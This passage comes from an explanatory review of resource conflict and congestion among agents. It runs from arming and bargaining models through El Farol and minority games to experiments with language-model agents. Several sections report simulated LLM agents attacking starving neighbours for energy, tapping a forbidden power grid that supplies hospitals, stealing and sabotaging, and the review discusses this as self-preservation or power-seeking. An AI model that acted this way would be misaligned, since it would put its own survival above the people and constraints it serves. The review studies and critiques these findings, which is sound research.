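At low decisiveness, the poorer agent gets more than the 40 it could have produced in peace. At m = 2, it gets less than 40 but still narrows the relative gap. At m = 4, the richer agent gets 85% of the output, more than its original share of the resources. This agrees with Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side gains relatively only when decisiveness is high enough. In every row, the richer agent is worse off than in peace, so it has the most to gain from secure property.

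The levelling also depends on simplifying assumptions. Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that agents with more resources are more likely to win if the agents dislike risk, or if their products or inputs are worth more in combination. One side can also have an advantage when both put in equal effort, as defenders often do. Skaperdas and Vaidya represent this by giving the two efforts different weights in the formula.

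The less productive of two agents can end up with more of the output. A more productive agent gives up more output for each unit of resources it spends on fighting, so it arms less. Suppose one agent produces four times as much per unit of resources as its rival, and m is 1. If both still produce something, the less productive agent spends twice as much on fighting and gets two thirds of the total output. Skaperdas relates this to the repeated conquest of settled, productive states by nomads from Central Asia. He also cites work by Gonzalez showing that an agent may reject a better technology even if it is free, because adopting it would put the agent at a disadvantage in conflict.

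The model assumes that skill in production does not help in fighting. But a software agent that writes better programs may also be better at breaking into a rival's system, so it might not lose out in this way.

### Arming and still settling

Agents can arm without ending up in a fight. In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's model, agents first choose how much to arm, then negotiate over the output and fight only if they fail to agree. If a fight would destroy part of the output, there is a bargaining range, as in Fearon's account. Arms still matter because they improve what an agent can expect if negotiations fail.

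How much the agents arm depends on the rule they expect to use to divide the output. Suppose each agent has 100, m is 1, and a fight would destroy 40% of the output.

| Expected outcome | Each agent's spending on arms | Each agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 50 | 30 |
| They divide the output by their odds of winning | 50 | 50 |
| They split the gain from avoiding a fight equally | 37.5 | 62.5 |
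| Neither can take anything from the other | 0 | 100 |

Dividing the output according to each agent's odds of winning saves what a fight would destroy, but it leaves the incentive to arm unchanged. Splitting the gain from avoiding a fight equally, which is Nash's bargaining solution with war as the disagreement point, makes arms less useful because part of each agent's share no longer depends on them. Under this rule, more destructive weapons lead to less arming: if a fight would destroy 80% of the output instead of 40%, each agent would spend only about 17 on arms.

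Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite work by Anbarci and colleagues, who compared three bargaining rules and found that agents armed more under rules that gave more weight to what each could get by fighting. A norm against using threats in negotiations could therefore save resources even if neither agent's share changed. Agents would still keep some arms, because an unarmed agent would be defenseless if its rival ignored the norm.

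### Why a longer future can favour war

In many repeated games, agents that care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. When agents have to arm, caring more about the future can instead make them more likely to fight. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider two agents that contest a fixed prize in each of two rounds. If they settle in the first round, they have to arm again in the second. If they fight in the first round, the war damages both prizes and eliminates the loser, and the winner takes what is left of both without having to arm again.

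Let f be the fraction of the prizes that survives a war, and d the agents' discount factor. Two equally armed agents prefer war if

f > (1 + d) / (1 + d + dm/2).

Suppose each prize is worth 200, m is 1 and 85% of the value survives a war. Leaving aside the first round's arms, which the agents have already paid for, their average payoffs are:

| Discount factor | Payoff from settling | Payoff from war | Better choice |
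|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 117 | 111 | Settle |
| 0.9 | 152 | 162 | War |

The patient agents fight even though they know each other's strength, because the winner will never have to arm again. They value that saving more than impatient agents do. Higher decisiveness also makes war more attractive, because peace would then require more arming. But when m is 1 and war destroys more than 20% of the prizes, even agents with a discount factor of 1 prefer to settle.

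Both agents would do better if neither armed in the second round, but neither can credibly commit to staying unarmed. War breaks out because an armed peace keeps using up resources. Unlike a preventive war, such a war doesn't require a change in either side's strength.

Winning a war lets an agent stop putting resources into arms only if the victory lasts. If the loser can return from a backup copy, or another rival takes its place, the winner must keep arming and gains much less from the war. A longer future therefore raises the risk of war most when two agents have no other rivals, are roughly equal in strength and can eliminate each other permanently.

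## Do artificial agents attack each other when resources run short?

In the models of arming, a shortage raises fighting only under certain conditions, for example when agents need the resource to survive. Researchers can test this more directly in simulations by reducing the food, giving the agents a way to hurt each other and counting how often they use it. Scarcity clearly led trained agents to attack more. Results for language-model agents are mixed, and the choice of model often affects them more than the amount of food does.

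### Apples and a beam

In Gathering, the oldest of these experiments, two trained agents collect apples in a grid world and can fire a beam at each other. An apple is worth one point and grows back after a delay. Two hits remove a rival for a set time. Leibo and colleagues varied the regrowth delay and the removal time, trained the agents for 40 million steps in each setting, and measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were on the map.

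Agents fired at each other more when apples grew back slowly and when a hit removed the rival for longer. If apples grow back fast enough, one agent can't collect them all even when it is alone, so a rival doesn't reduce the number it collects. When apples are scarce, every apple the rival takes is one the agent could have had. Firing benefits an agent only later, when it has the apples to itself, which is probably why more patient agents fired more. In the most abundant settings, even patient agents didn't learn to attack.

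Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones to see what kind of game this was. When it was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. Two aggressive agents keep removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent never gets that time when it faces an aggressive one.

Agents with larger neural networks were also more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than walking to an apple, and a larger network makes the harder skill easier to learn. In a second game, Wolfpack, two hunters earn more if they are close together when one of them catches the prey. Coordination is the harder skill in that game, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. Larger networks therefore don't make trained agents more aggressive in every game.

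Scarcity led these agents to attack because attacking got them more apples, and training reinforced whatever did that. The agents could not die and had not been trained on human writing, so they were not attacking to survive or imitating behavior described in text.

### Two language models with no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put language models into a version of Sugarscape on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1, sending a message uses 1 and reproducing uses 150. A food source gives 50. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can give energy to a neighbour, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt contains these rules but no instruction to survive and no other goal.

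In the harshest test, two copies of one model started next to each other with 20 units each, and no food ever appeared. An agent that stayed still could last about 20 steps. Killing its neighbour at once would roughly double that, but the attacker would still die. The table shows the share of trials in which agents attacked or shared, first with the default prompt and then with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game."

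| Model | Attacked, default | Shared, default | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

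(For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Masumori and Ikegami's prose contradicts their own table, which these figures follow.)

Some attackers gave a reason, including one that sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." In many other trials, the two agents searched for food together until both died.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state how many trials they ran per model and prompt. The number was almost certainly six, because every rate is a multiple of one sixth and the averages and standard deviations they give for sharing fit six trials exactly. With so few trials, GPT-4o's five attacks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%, and a model that never attacked could still have a true rate as high as 46%. If the "game" sentence made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 8% of the time, so the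 fall from 83.3% to 16.7% is suggestive at best.

The difference between models is better supported. Five of the eight models never attacked under the default prompt, in what must have been 30 trials, while GPT-4o attacked in five of its six trials. Masumori and Ikegami also conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 are large and never attacked.

More seriously, no pair of agents played the same trial with food, so the trial can't show that scarcity caused the attacks. In a longer simulation with food on the map and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also sometimes attacked.

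### An economy in which thinking costs energy

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, tied survival to something language-model agents really do use up, which is computation. Each time an agent generates text, it pays

C = 0.015 × T × √S,

where T is the number of tokens (word fragments) it generates and S is the size of its model in billions of parameters. A thousand tokens cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units of energy and a 9-billion-parameter model 45.

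Five agents, each running on a different small open model, interact for 30 rounds. In each round, they recommend actions to one another, then each chooses to attempt a job, donate energy or do nothing. The jobs are exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent with no energy shuts down until another agent donates some.

The competitive prompt told agents to maximize their own energy, and the cooperative prompt told them to maximize the group's total energy. Under the competitive prompt, no agent donated in the standard version. Under the cooperative prompt, 29% of the actions taken by the agent running on Gemma4-E4B were donations. Most donations went to the two largest models, which kept running out of energy because they wrote more and used more energy per token. The donations kept those two active for longer but were a poor use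 of the group's energy, since both gained less than half of what they used. Gemma4-E4B shut down in two of the five cooperative runs.

In another variant, Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round.

| Average rounds active, out of 30 | Competitive, 12 jobs | Competitive, 6 jobs | Cooperative, 12 jobs | Cooperative, 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
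| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.0 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 9.2 | 19.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 9.8 |

The small models coped well. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs reduced the effort of choosing, and the agents did use less energy on their decisions. But six jobs were still enough for five agents, so only the best-paid jobs had become scarce. With five runs per setting and large variation between runs, the changes for the two larger models could be noise.

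A separate variant added sabotage by letting an agent spend 10 units to make one job worthless to everyone. Agents did this four times across all runs, and all four cases involved Qwen3-8B under the competitive prompt.

This result is weak evidence that the agents are peaceful. Sabotage used up the agent's turn, so a saboteur gave up the chance to earn up to 800 units and took nothing from its rivals, who had 11 other jobs to choose from. Hansen and colleagues also kept all 12 jobs in this variant, so they didn't test whether a shortage makes sabotage more common. Agents did look after themselves in ways that gave up less. Under the competitive prompt, they more often recommended the same job to several rivals, who would then have to split the reward.

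### Experiments that vary the shortage

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) varied scarcity in the Survival Arena, a grid world where 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet could attack each other. Scarcity was set by how much food each agent burned per turn. Attacks fell from 76 and 85 in two runs at the lowest setting to 19 at the highest, largely because hungrier agents died sooner and so had fewer turns. The share of actions that were attacks changed less, from about 12% in one of the runs at the lowest setting to 9% at the highest. Most settings had a single run, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

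*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a world where agents die of hunger or old age and can give energy to a neighbour or take it from one. Conflict was rare. In one episode an agent took energy from a neighbour, the neighbour took some back and warned that it would defend itself, and the first agent moved away. Aggression was more common with plentiful food than in most of the scarce conditions, but the agents with plentiful food also had a longer memory, so food alone may not explain the difference.

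*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) provides the best evidence that scarcity worsens behaviour, although the victims in its scenario are people rather than other agents. Four copies of a model must survive 13 turns, and each uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplies hospitals and homes. In the scarce condition, all four could survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other two conditions, they start with all the power they need.

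Five of the eleven models changed their behaviour significantly with the level of resources. In runs of at most 52 actions, Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid about 20 times when power was abundant and 31 times when it was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did so in any condition. Agents hardly ever gave each other power, even when sharing could have saved them all.

### Newer models

Later studies changed both the game and the model, so none strictly replicates the trial with two starving agents. Newer models do attack in these studies. In Chupilkin's game, 65% of two-agent matches played by GPT-5 and three other models ended with an attack, although nothing in that game was scarce.

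In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running on GPT-5 mini built industry and armies. An agent with a larger army than its neighbour could seize the neighbour's industry, and eliminating everyone else counted as a victory. Attacks nearly tripled when agents could see what their neighbours owned, though part of the increase may be because these runs lasted longer. In a later set of runs with visible holdings, agents made an average of 303 attacks per run, out of at most 800 possible. When agents could also announce their plans, attacks rose slightly to 334, and the share of agents that survived fell from 65% to 35%.

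Theft is common among the newest models too. In *HarvestBench* (2026), a farming game, every model took corn from a neighbour's field, and only Sonnet 5 and Sol took less than half of it. A briefing that stressed morality cut the killing of animals by 80 percentage points in five of six models but had no significant effect on theft.

### Why some agents attack

Masumori and Ikegami think that language models learn from human writing to preserve themselves. If one general drive caused the attacks, it should also appear when a model's survival is threatened in other ways. Their second experiment allows a check, because they told agents to fetch a treasure beyond a poison zone and warned them that the poison would kill them. GPT-4o obeyed in only a third of these trials, which fits the idea. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time, and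 Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked, usually refused to cross.

Other results also show that survival and aggression don't always go together. In one version of TerraLingua, the prompt contained only the physical rules of the world, yet populations lasted about 1,590 steps on average with little aggression, so models can evidently look after themselves without being instructed to. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the forbidden grid even when it had all the power it needed. *Human Values Matter* (2026) classifies an attack by a starving agent as self-preservation and an attack by an agent that already has enough as power-seeking, and a survival drive could explain only the first.

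A model might instead be continuing a familiar story. Castaways often turn on each other in fiction, and an apology before a killing sounds like a line from such a story. Story continuation is hard to tell apart from a survival drive, since a model could have learned the drive from the same stories. One test is to change the genre of the prompt, but the results conflict. The "game" sentence may have changed GPT-4o's behaviour. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found no significant difference when a game about contributions to a common fund was retold as a community project, though that check used a single run. A stronger test would compare otherwise identical models trained with and without such stories.

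The agents may attack partly because the prompt invites them to, but that doesn't seem to explain all the results. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, the form that an agent fills in at every step has an optional line for choosing an agent to attack. An attack uses no energy and doesn't take up the agent's move. A model that sometimes fills in optional lines would kill occasionally whether or not it was hungry, and the steady rate of roughly 10% in the Survival Arena looks a little like that. But five of Masumori and Ikegami's models left the line empty in every default trial. GPT-5 mini could attack in all of Bhandary and colleagues' runs but did so far more when it could see whom it could beat. *Survive at All Costs* (2026), a test of harmful choices under survival pressure, replaced a list of specific actions with a general choice between obeying ethics and law and protecting oneself.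 Most models then chose the harmful side more often, so models can choose harm without being offered a specific harmful action.

Wording clearly matters, but its effect varies. Masumori and Ikegami got similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) reports that adding explicit payoffs to a realistic scenario made the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash 15 to 30 percentage points less likely to choose the option that was best for everyone, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet hardly changed. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) shows that the same model can follow a suggested choice under one wording and ignore it after a trivial rephrasing.

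Messages to an agent can also more than offset the effect of scarcity. In Mohammadi and Yavari's simulation, scarcity raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the forbidden grid from 47% to 69% of the possible maximum. When the program added messages describing guilt after each use and satisfaction after helpful acts, the rate under scarcity dropped to 15%.

Whether agents attack probably also depends a good deal on what the attacker gives up and gains. In the two-agent trial, an agent could kill its neighbour at no loss to itself and take all its energy, and three of eight models did so. In the Energy Society, sabotage used up a turn and gained the agent nothing, and agents almost never chose it. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the comparison is only suggestive. A researcher could settle the matter by keeping one model and one prompt, varying only the food and what an attacker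 gives up, and running far more than six trials. Detecting a fall in attacks from 50% to 20% with reasonable confidence would take about 40 trials in each condition.

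## What happens when too many agents want the same capacity at once?

Agents that never attack each other can still leave each other with nothing if they all request the same resource at once. Overloading a shared capacity does no lasting damage, but it can waste the whole round. Overloads are hard to avoid because each agent has to predict what the others will request while they are trying to predict the same about that agent.

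### The El Farol bar problem

Arthur gave the classic version of this problem in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Every Thursday, 100 people decide whether to go to El Farol, a real bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them go. They can't consult each other, and they know only how many people went in past weeks.

Suppose all 100 people use the same forecast to decide whether to go. If it predicts 40 visitors, everyone goes, and if it predicts 80, nobody does. A forecast on one side of the threshold puts attendance on the other side, so it is wrong whenever everyone believes it. Better data wouldn't help, because the error comes from everyone using the same forecast. A shared forecast can be right if people randomize. If each person goes with probability 0.6, a forecast of about 60 is right. Arthur noted this kind of equilibrium but thought it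 didn't explain how people would reach it by ordinary reasoning.

He therefore simulated people who reason by trial and error. Each of his 100 rule-based agents got a random handful of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and acted on whichever had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. The agents kept switching rules, but at any time about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 visitors and 60% predicted fewer.

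The population corrects itself because a rule becomes less accurate when too many agents adopt it. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowded bar for a while, only about 30 people would come. Rules that predicted about 30 would then look accurate, and more agents would adopt them and go. This works only if the rules differ enough. If every rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 agents would go every week.

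Human groups behave similarly. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decide whether to enter a market with limited room. The number of entrants settles near capacity, even though individual choices remain hard to predict.

### The minority game

Challet and Zhang (1997) simplified the bar problem further in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Players know only which side won in each of the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible recent history. With a memory of three rounds, there are 8 histories and therefore 256 strategies. Each player holds a few random strategies, tracks how well each would have done, and plays the one with the best record.

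With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win. If 1,000 choose the same side, only one player wins, so large swings in attendance waste possible wins. Challet and Zhang found that the swings shrank as players' memory increased from 6 rounds to 10. When players with different memories competed, those with longer memories won more often, though the advantage levelled off once memory reached about 6 rounds. Giving each player more strategies generally made results worse, apparently because players switched too often.

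They also tried replacing the worst player at regular intervals with a copy of the best. The swings shrank over time if each copy could differ slightly from the original, but with perfect copies the population filled with clones and the waste became enormous. Better memory also helped in this game.

### The coin-flip baseline

Challet and Zhang left out players who choose at random. Random choice is a useful baseline because it requires no forecasting at all. Suppose N agents share a resource with capacity C, and each asks for it with probability C/N. Average demand then equals capacity, and the chance of an overload follows from the binomial distribution. With seven agents and a capacity of 2, each asks with probability 2/7:

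- Nobody asks: (5/7)⁷ = 9.5%
- One agent asks: 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ = 26.6%
- Two agents ask: 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ = 31.9%

Demand exceeds capacity in about 32% of rounds. With a capacity of 5 and a request probability of 5/7, an overload requires six or seven requests, which happens in about 36% of rounds.

The agents could avoid most overloads by asking less often. At a capacity of 2, if each agent asked with probability 1/7, the overload rate would fall to 6.5%, but average demand would be only half of capacity. A low overload rate therefore does not by itself show that agents share a resource well.

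Whether agents do better or worse than coins depends largely on how their choices are correlated. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the variance of demand as

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where p is each agent's chance of asking and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices. For coins, ρ is 0. If all seven agents always act alike, ρ is 1 and the variance is seven times as large. If ρ is negative, the variance is smaller than for coins, and at −1/6 it disappears. Exactly two agents would then ask in every round, for example by taking turns.

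Varied strategies can work better than random choice because opposite strategies offset each other. In the minority game, two players with opposite strategies always add one player to each side, whereas two players who toss coins land on the same side half the time. If everyone decided whether to go to El Farol by tossing a coin with the right odds, attendance would typically miss 60 by about five people, but it wouldn't vary if the same people always went and the rest always stayed home.

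### Seven small models

Johnson, a physicist at George Washington University, compared the coin-flip baseline with seven agents that used small language models only to forecast demand. Two of the agents shared the same version of GPT-2, so there were six models in all. Code outside the models chose each agent's action. It first added up the probabilities that the agent's model gave to every demand figure from 0 to C. The sum, f, is the model's estimate of the chance that demand will be no more than C.

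The code combined this forecast with the agent's disposition, a number d between 0 and 1:

chance of asking = d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)

Suppose the forecast gives a 20% chance that demand will fit within capacity. A pure follower (d = 1) asks with probability 20%, and a pure anti-follower (d = 0) with probability 80%. An agent with d = 0.5 asks half the time, whatever the forecast. An agent scored a point if it asked and demand fitted, or if it held back and there was an overload. Otherwise it lost a point.

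Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions | Factions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in practice: each agent asks with probability C/N | None | No |
| 2 | Identical | Change with experience | No |
| 3 | Different | All follow their forecast | No |
| 4 | Different | Change with experience | No |
| 5 | Different | Change with experience | Yes |

Johnson calculated the first two levels mathematically. Levels 3 to 5 ran for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds, at every capacity from 1 to 6.

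When capacity was low, the coin-flippers at level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 had the most. From a capacity of 4 upwards, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload rates fell almost to zero. The curves crossed where capacity was about half the number of agents, including with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concluded that the capacity-to-population ratio, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps. A city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should run identical cheap software on them, while one with five stations should invest in varied models that learn.

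At a capacity of 1, the agents at level 5 overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, yet followers won 84.2% of the time. Holding back during an overload also counts as a win. Demand stayed within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so at least 75.7 of the 84.2 percentage points came from rounds in which the followers didn't ask for the resource. Johnson takes these results to mean that some individuals profit while the system fails, but the followers hardly ever got the resource, although they were good at predicting overloads.

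### Why factions help under scarcity and hurt under abundance

At level 5, the agents usually split into a faction of three followers, a faction of three anti-followers and one agent on its own. With 15 agents, adding factions lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when capacity was 40% of the population, but raised it by 8.9 points when capacity was 67%.

Johnson explains this through the variance of demand. If the members of a faction always act together, the faction adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its size. Seven agents split into factions of 3, 3 and 1 give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, while a single herd of seven gives 49 and seven independent agents would give 7. In Johnson's account, factions help under scarcity because they prevent larger herds from forming. Under abundance, agents without factions act more independently, so factions make the swings in demand larger.

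The explanation for scarcity seems incomplete, because smaller swings prevent overloads only when average demand is at or below capacity. When average demand is above capacity, larger swings reduce overloads by bringing demand within capacity more often. Average demand in the experiment doesn't appear to have changed with capacity. The starting dispositions were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so if all seven models made the same forecast, their average chance of asking under the formula would be exactly one half at any capacity. Johnson reports that average demand stayed around 3 to 4 even when capacity was higher.

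The following table shows overload rates for seven agents, calculated with simple probability. In the last two columns, agents ask for capacity half the time on average, and each faction decides with a single coin toss.

| Capacity | Independent, asking with probability C/7 | Independent, asking half the time | Factions of 3, 3 and 1, asking half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 75% |
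| 2 | 32% | 77% | 75% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 25% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 25% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 13% |

These coins reproduce the main pattern of Johnson's results without any language model. Agents that ask half the time do worse than the baseline at capacities up to 3 and better from 4 upwards, so the crossover falls at about half the population. Factions lower the overload rate at capacities of 1 and 2 and raise it from 4 upwards. The table treats the factions as independent, whereas Johnson's tended to oppose each other, so it only roughly models the experiment. Still, the crossover may come mostly from how often the agents ask rather than how intelligent they are.

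### Large commercial models

Johnson cites the earlier study by Mori and Johnson as evidence that the problem isn't limited to small models. Groups of three or four commercial models played a game with the same scoring in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. Each agent's prompt included the number of players, the capacity and an instruction to maximize its own score, and could also include a personality, such as "cautious" or "optimistic".

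With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. The smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8%. Agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

Personality made a larger difference than model size. With a capacity of 1, three cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as if each had requested capacity at random with probability one third. Three trend-followers overloaded it in 81% of rounds and three optimists in 89%. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that personalities and other settings varied between the runs with large and small models, so model size may not explain the gap. They also give no margins of error for the two rates.

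Another of Mori and Johnson's figures is hard to reconcile with the 72.5%. An overload in the four-agent game requires at least three requests, so the average agent must have made a request during an overload in at least 54% of all rounds. But they place 19 of the 20 large-model agents from four-agent runs in a cluster that averages 20.6% on this measure. The cluster has only 42 members, too few to bring the average that low, so both figures can't be right if they describe the same runs.

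The scoring also rewards agents for asking more often than the baseline does. An agent wins by holding back only if all three others ask, and wins by asking if at most one other does. These two events are equally likely when each agent asks with a probability of about 0.65, which is a Nash equilibrium. At that rate, agents overload the system in about 57% of rounds, slightly more often than the smaller models did. The smaller models' overload rate is therefore not evidence of poor reasoning, since agents that pursued their own scores perfectly could have overloaded the system just as often.

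### Do smarter agents really do worse?

Johnson's main study is weak evidence for this claim. The agents that did best under scarcity tossed coins that the researcher had set to the right probability, the capacity divided by the number of agents (C/N). The other agents knew neither number, so the study partly compares informed agents with uninformed ones. Simple agents without that information might toss fair coins, which would overload a capacity of 2 in 77% of rounds. If the city's cheap software can use the number of cars and charging stations, more sophisticated software could use it too.

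A separate program formed the factions by grouping agents with similar dispositions, and it moved agents when their loyalty ran low, so the factions don't show that language models form tribes either. Three agents started with dispositions above one half, three below and one exactly at it, which made a 3 + 3 + 1 split likely. Johnson found the same crossover with random starting dispositions, but left open whether agents would form such groups on their own.

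Johnson defends using such small models because cars and medical devices may have to run them without a reliable internet connection. That is a fair reason to study small models, but it doesn't justify generalizing the results to agents that can read the rules and reason about them.

Older studies disagree about whether more computation or memory helps agents share limited capacity. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) cites a 2007 study by Rand and Stonedahl in which agents that did more computation made poorer use of the bar. Challet and Zhang's players, however, did better with longer memories. The 2025 paper tested 20 GPT-4o agents that could talk to each other but weren't told the crowding threshold. In all ten runs, the number inside the bar settled slightly above the threshold, so the agents put up with mild crowding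 that a few departures would have ended.

Nobody appears to have published a replication of either George Washington University study or a direct reply to one. The closest newer test of model ability is by Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* They had copies of 13 models play single rounds of various games without communicating, and told each copy that the others ran on the same model. In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna nearly always did better than the worst equilibrium in which both players behave alike, including in games where the players had to choose different actions. Several smaller models came close to the worst possible result in those games. Among the 11 smaller models, size didn't predict success.

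These results are evidence against a general rule that smarter agents do worse, but we can infer little from them about large groups. In games between teams of two or three, most of the models tested scored below the equilibrium when sharing a congested resource. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost.

### Similar inputs and crowded servers

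More recent experiments suggest that similarity between agents matters more than their intelligence. *Theory of Scene* (2026) gives a reason why reasoning about others may not help. An agent that predicts an identical partner is in effect simulating itself, so it reaches the conclusion it already had. If the two agents need to choose different targets, something outside their shared reasoning has to distinguish them.

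*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows how a shared forecast can go wrong. In the main experiment, 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads each round. Travel time was 60 minutes if they split evenly and rose towards 100 minutes if nearly all took the same road. If each agent chose by flipping a fair coin, travel time would average 60.8 minutes.

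| Information the agents received | Typical average travel time |
|---|---|
| Only their own past travel times | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes |
| The same tip, with a warning that many drivers would switch to that road | 95 minutes |

Agents that knew only their own travel times switched roads almost in unison every day. With the warning, about 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected the other one to fill up. As in Arthur's bar, the forecast was wrong because nearly everyone acted on it. Arthur's agents dropped forecasts that failed, but these agents kept theirs, and the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds, even though any agent on the crowded road could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone.

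Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less willing to take the emptier road after the warning, but they didn't lock onto one road, and neither did GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning turned on. Groups of 20 people given the same warning stayed close to an even split. When only 12 of the 50 GPT agents received the warning and the rest saw yesterday's travel times, average travel time was lower than when all 50 received the warning or all 50 saw the travel times.

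The same researchers' server experiment, in which nine identical agents left one server idle, gives clearer evidence about the effect of similarity. One server had room for six jobs and the other for two. If each agent had chosen the larger server with probability 0.74, they would have completed an average of 7.40 of the eight possible jobs. Ezaki and colleagues found that none of five current models reached this figure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every job to the larger server and completed about six. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. Sol and Opus ran with more reasoning than Luna and Haiku but did no better or worse.

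The researchers then added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different number. The two conditions used the same set of prompts, grouped differently.

| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
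| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Each model chose the larger server about as often in one of the last two conditions as in the other, so the improvement came from agents within a group making different choices. In an earlier test, Sol never picked the smaller server when its number was below 0.7, but picked it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. With different numbers, Sol and Gemini came close to the coin-flip figure without being told the right odds. Haiku and Luna almost always ignored the numbers and kept crowding the larger server.

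Explicit rules worked only for some models. Sol and Haiku completed an average of 7.46 jobs when the prompt sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to the smaller server and all others to the larger one. When the rule covered only the low numbers and let the other agents choose, Haiku completed 7.33 jobs. Luna did worse under this partial rule than with no rule, because too many of the agents that could choose also picked the smaller server. An operator could instead assign the slots directly, through a queue or an auction.

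Crowding didn't always reduce the work completed. Haiku's agents still all chose the larger server when there were six jobs left instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline, but in those cases the server had room for every job they could have finished.

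## Can agents share a resource that regrows without exhausting it?

Overloading a server wastes a round, but overusing a shared stock, such as a fishery, also reduces later harvests.

### How much a stock can yield

Economists and biologists usually describe regrowth with the logistic rule. Let S be the current stock and K the carrying capacity, the largest stock that the environment supports. In one round the stock grows by

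rS(1 − S/K),

where r is the growth rate when the stock is small. Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed, and slow again when the lake is nearly full. It peaks halfway, at S = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield.

With K = 100 and r = 0.4, the yield is 10 units a round, so four agents can take 2.5 each indefinitely. If they take 3 each, they will exhaust the resource, though they might not notice the decline for a while. A stock of 50 falls to 48 after one round and 34 after seven, then runs out in the fourteenth. The decline speeds up because a smaller stock regrows less.

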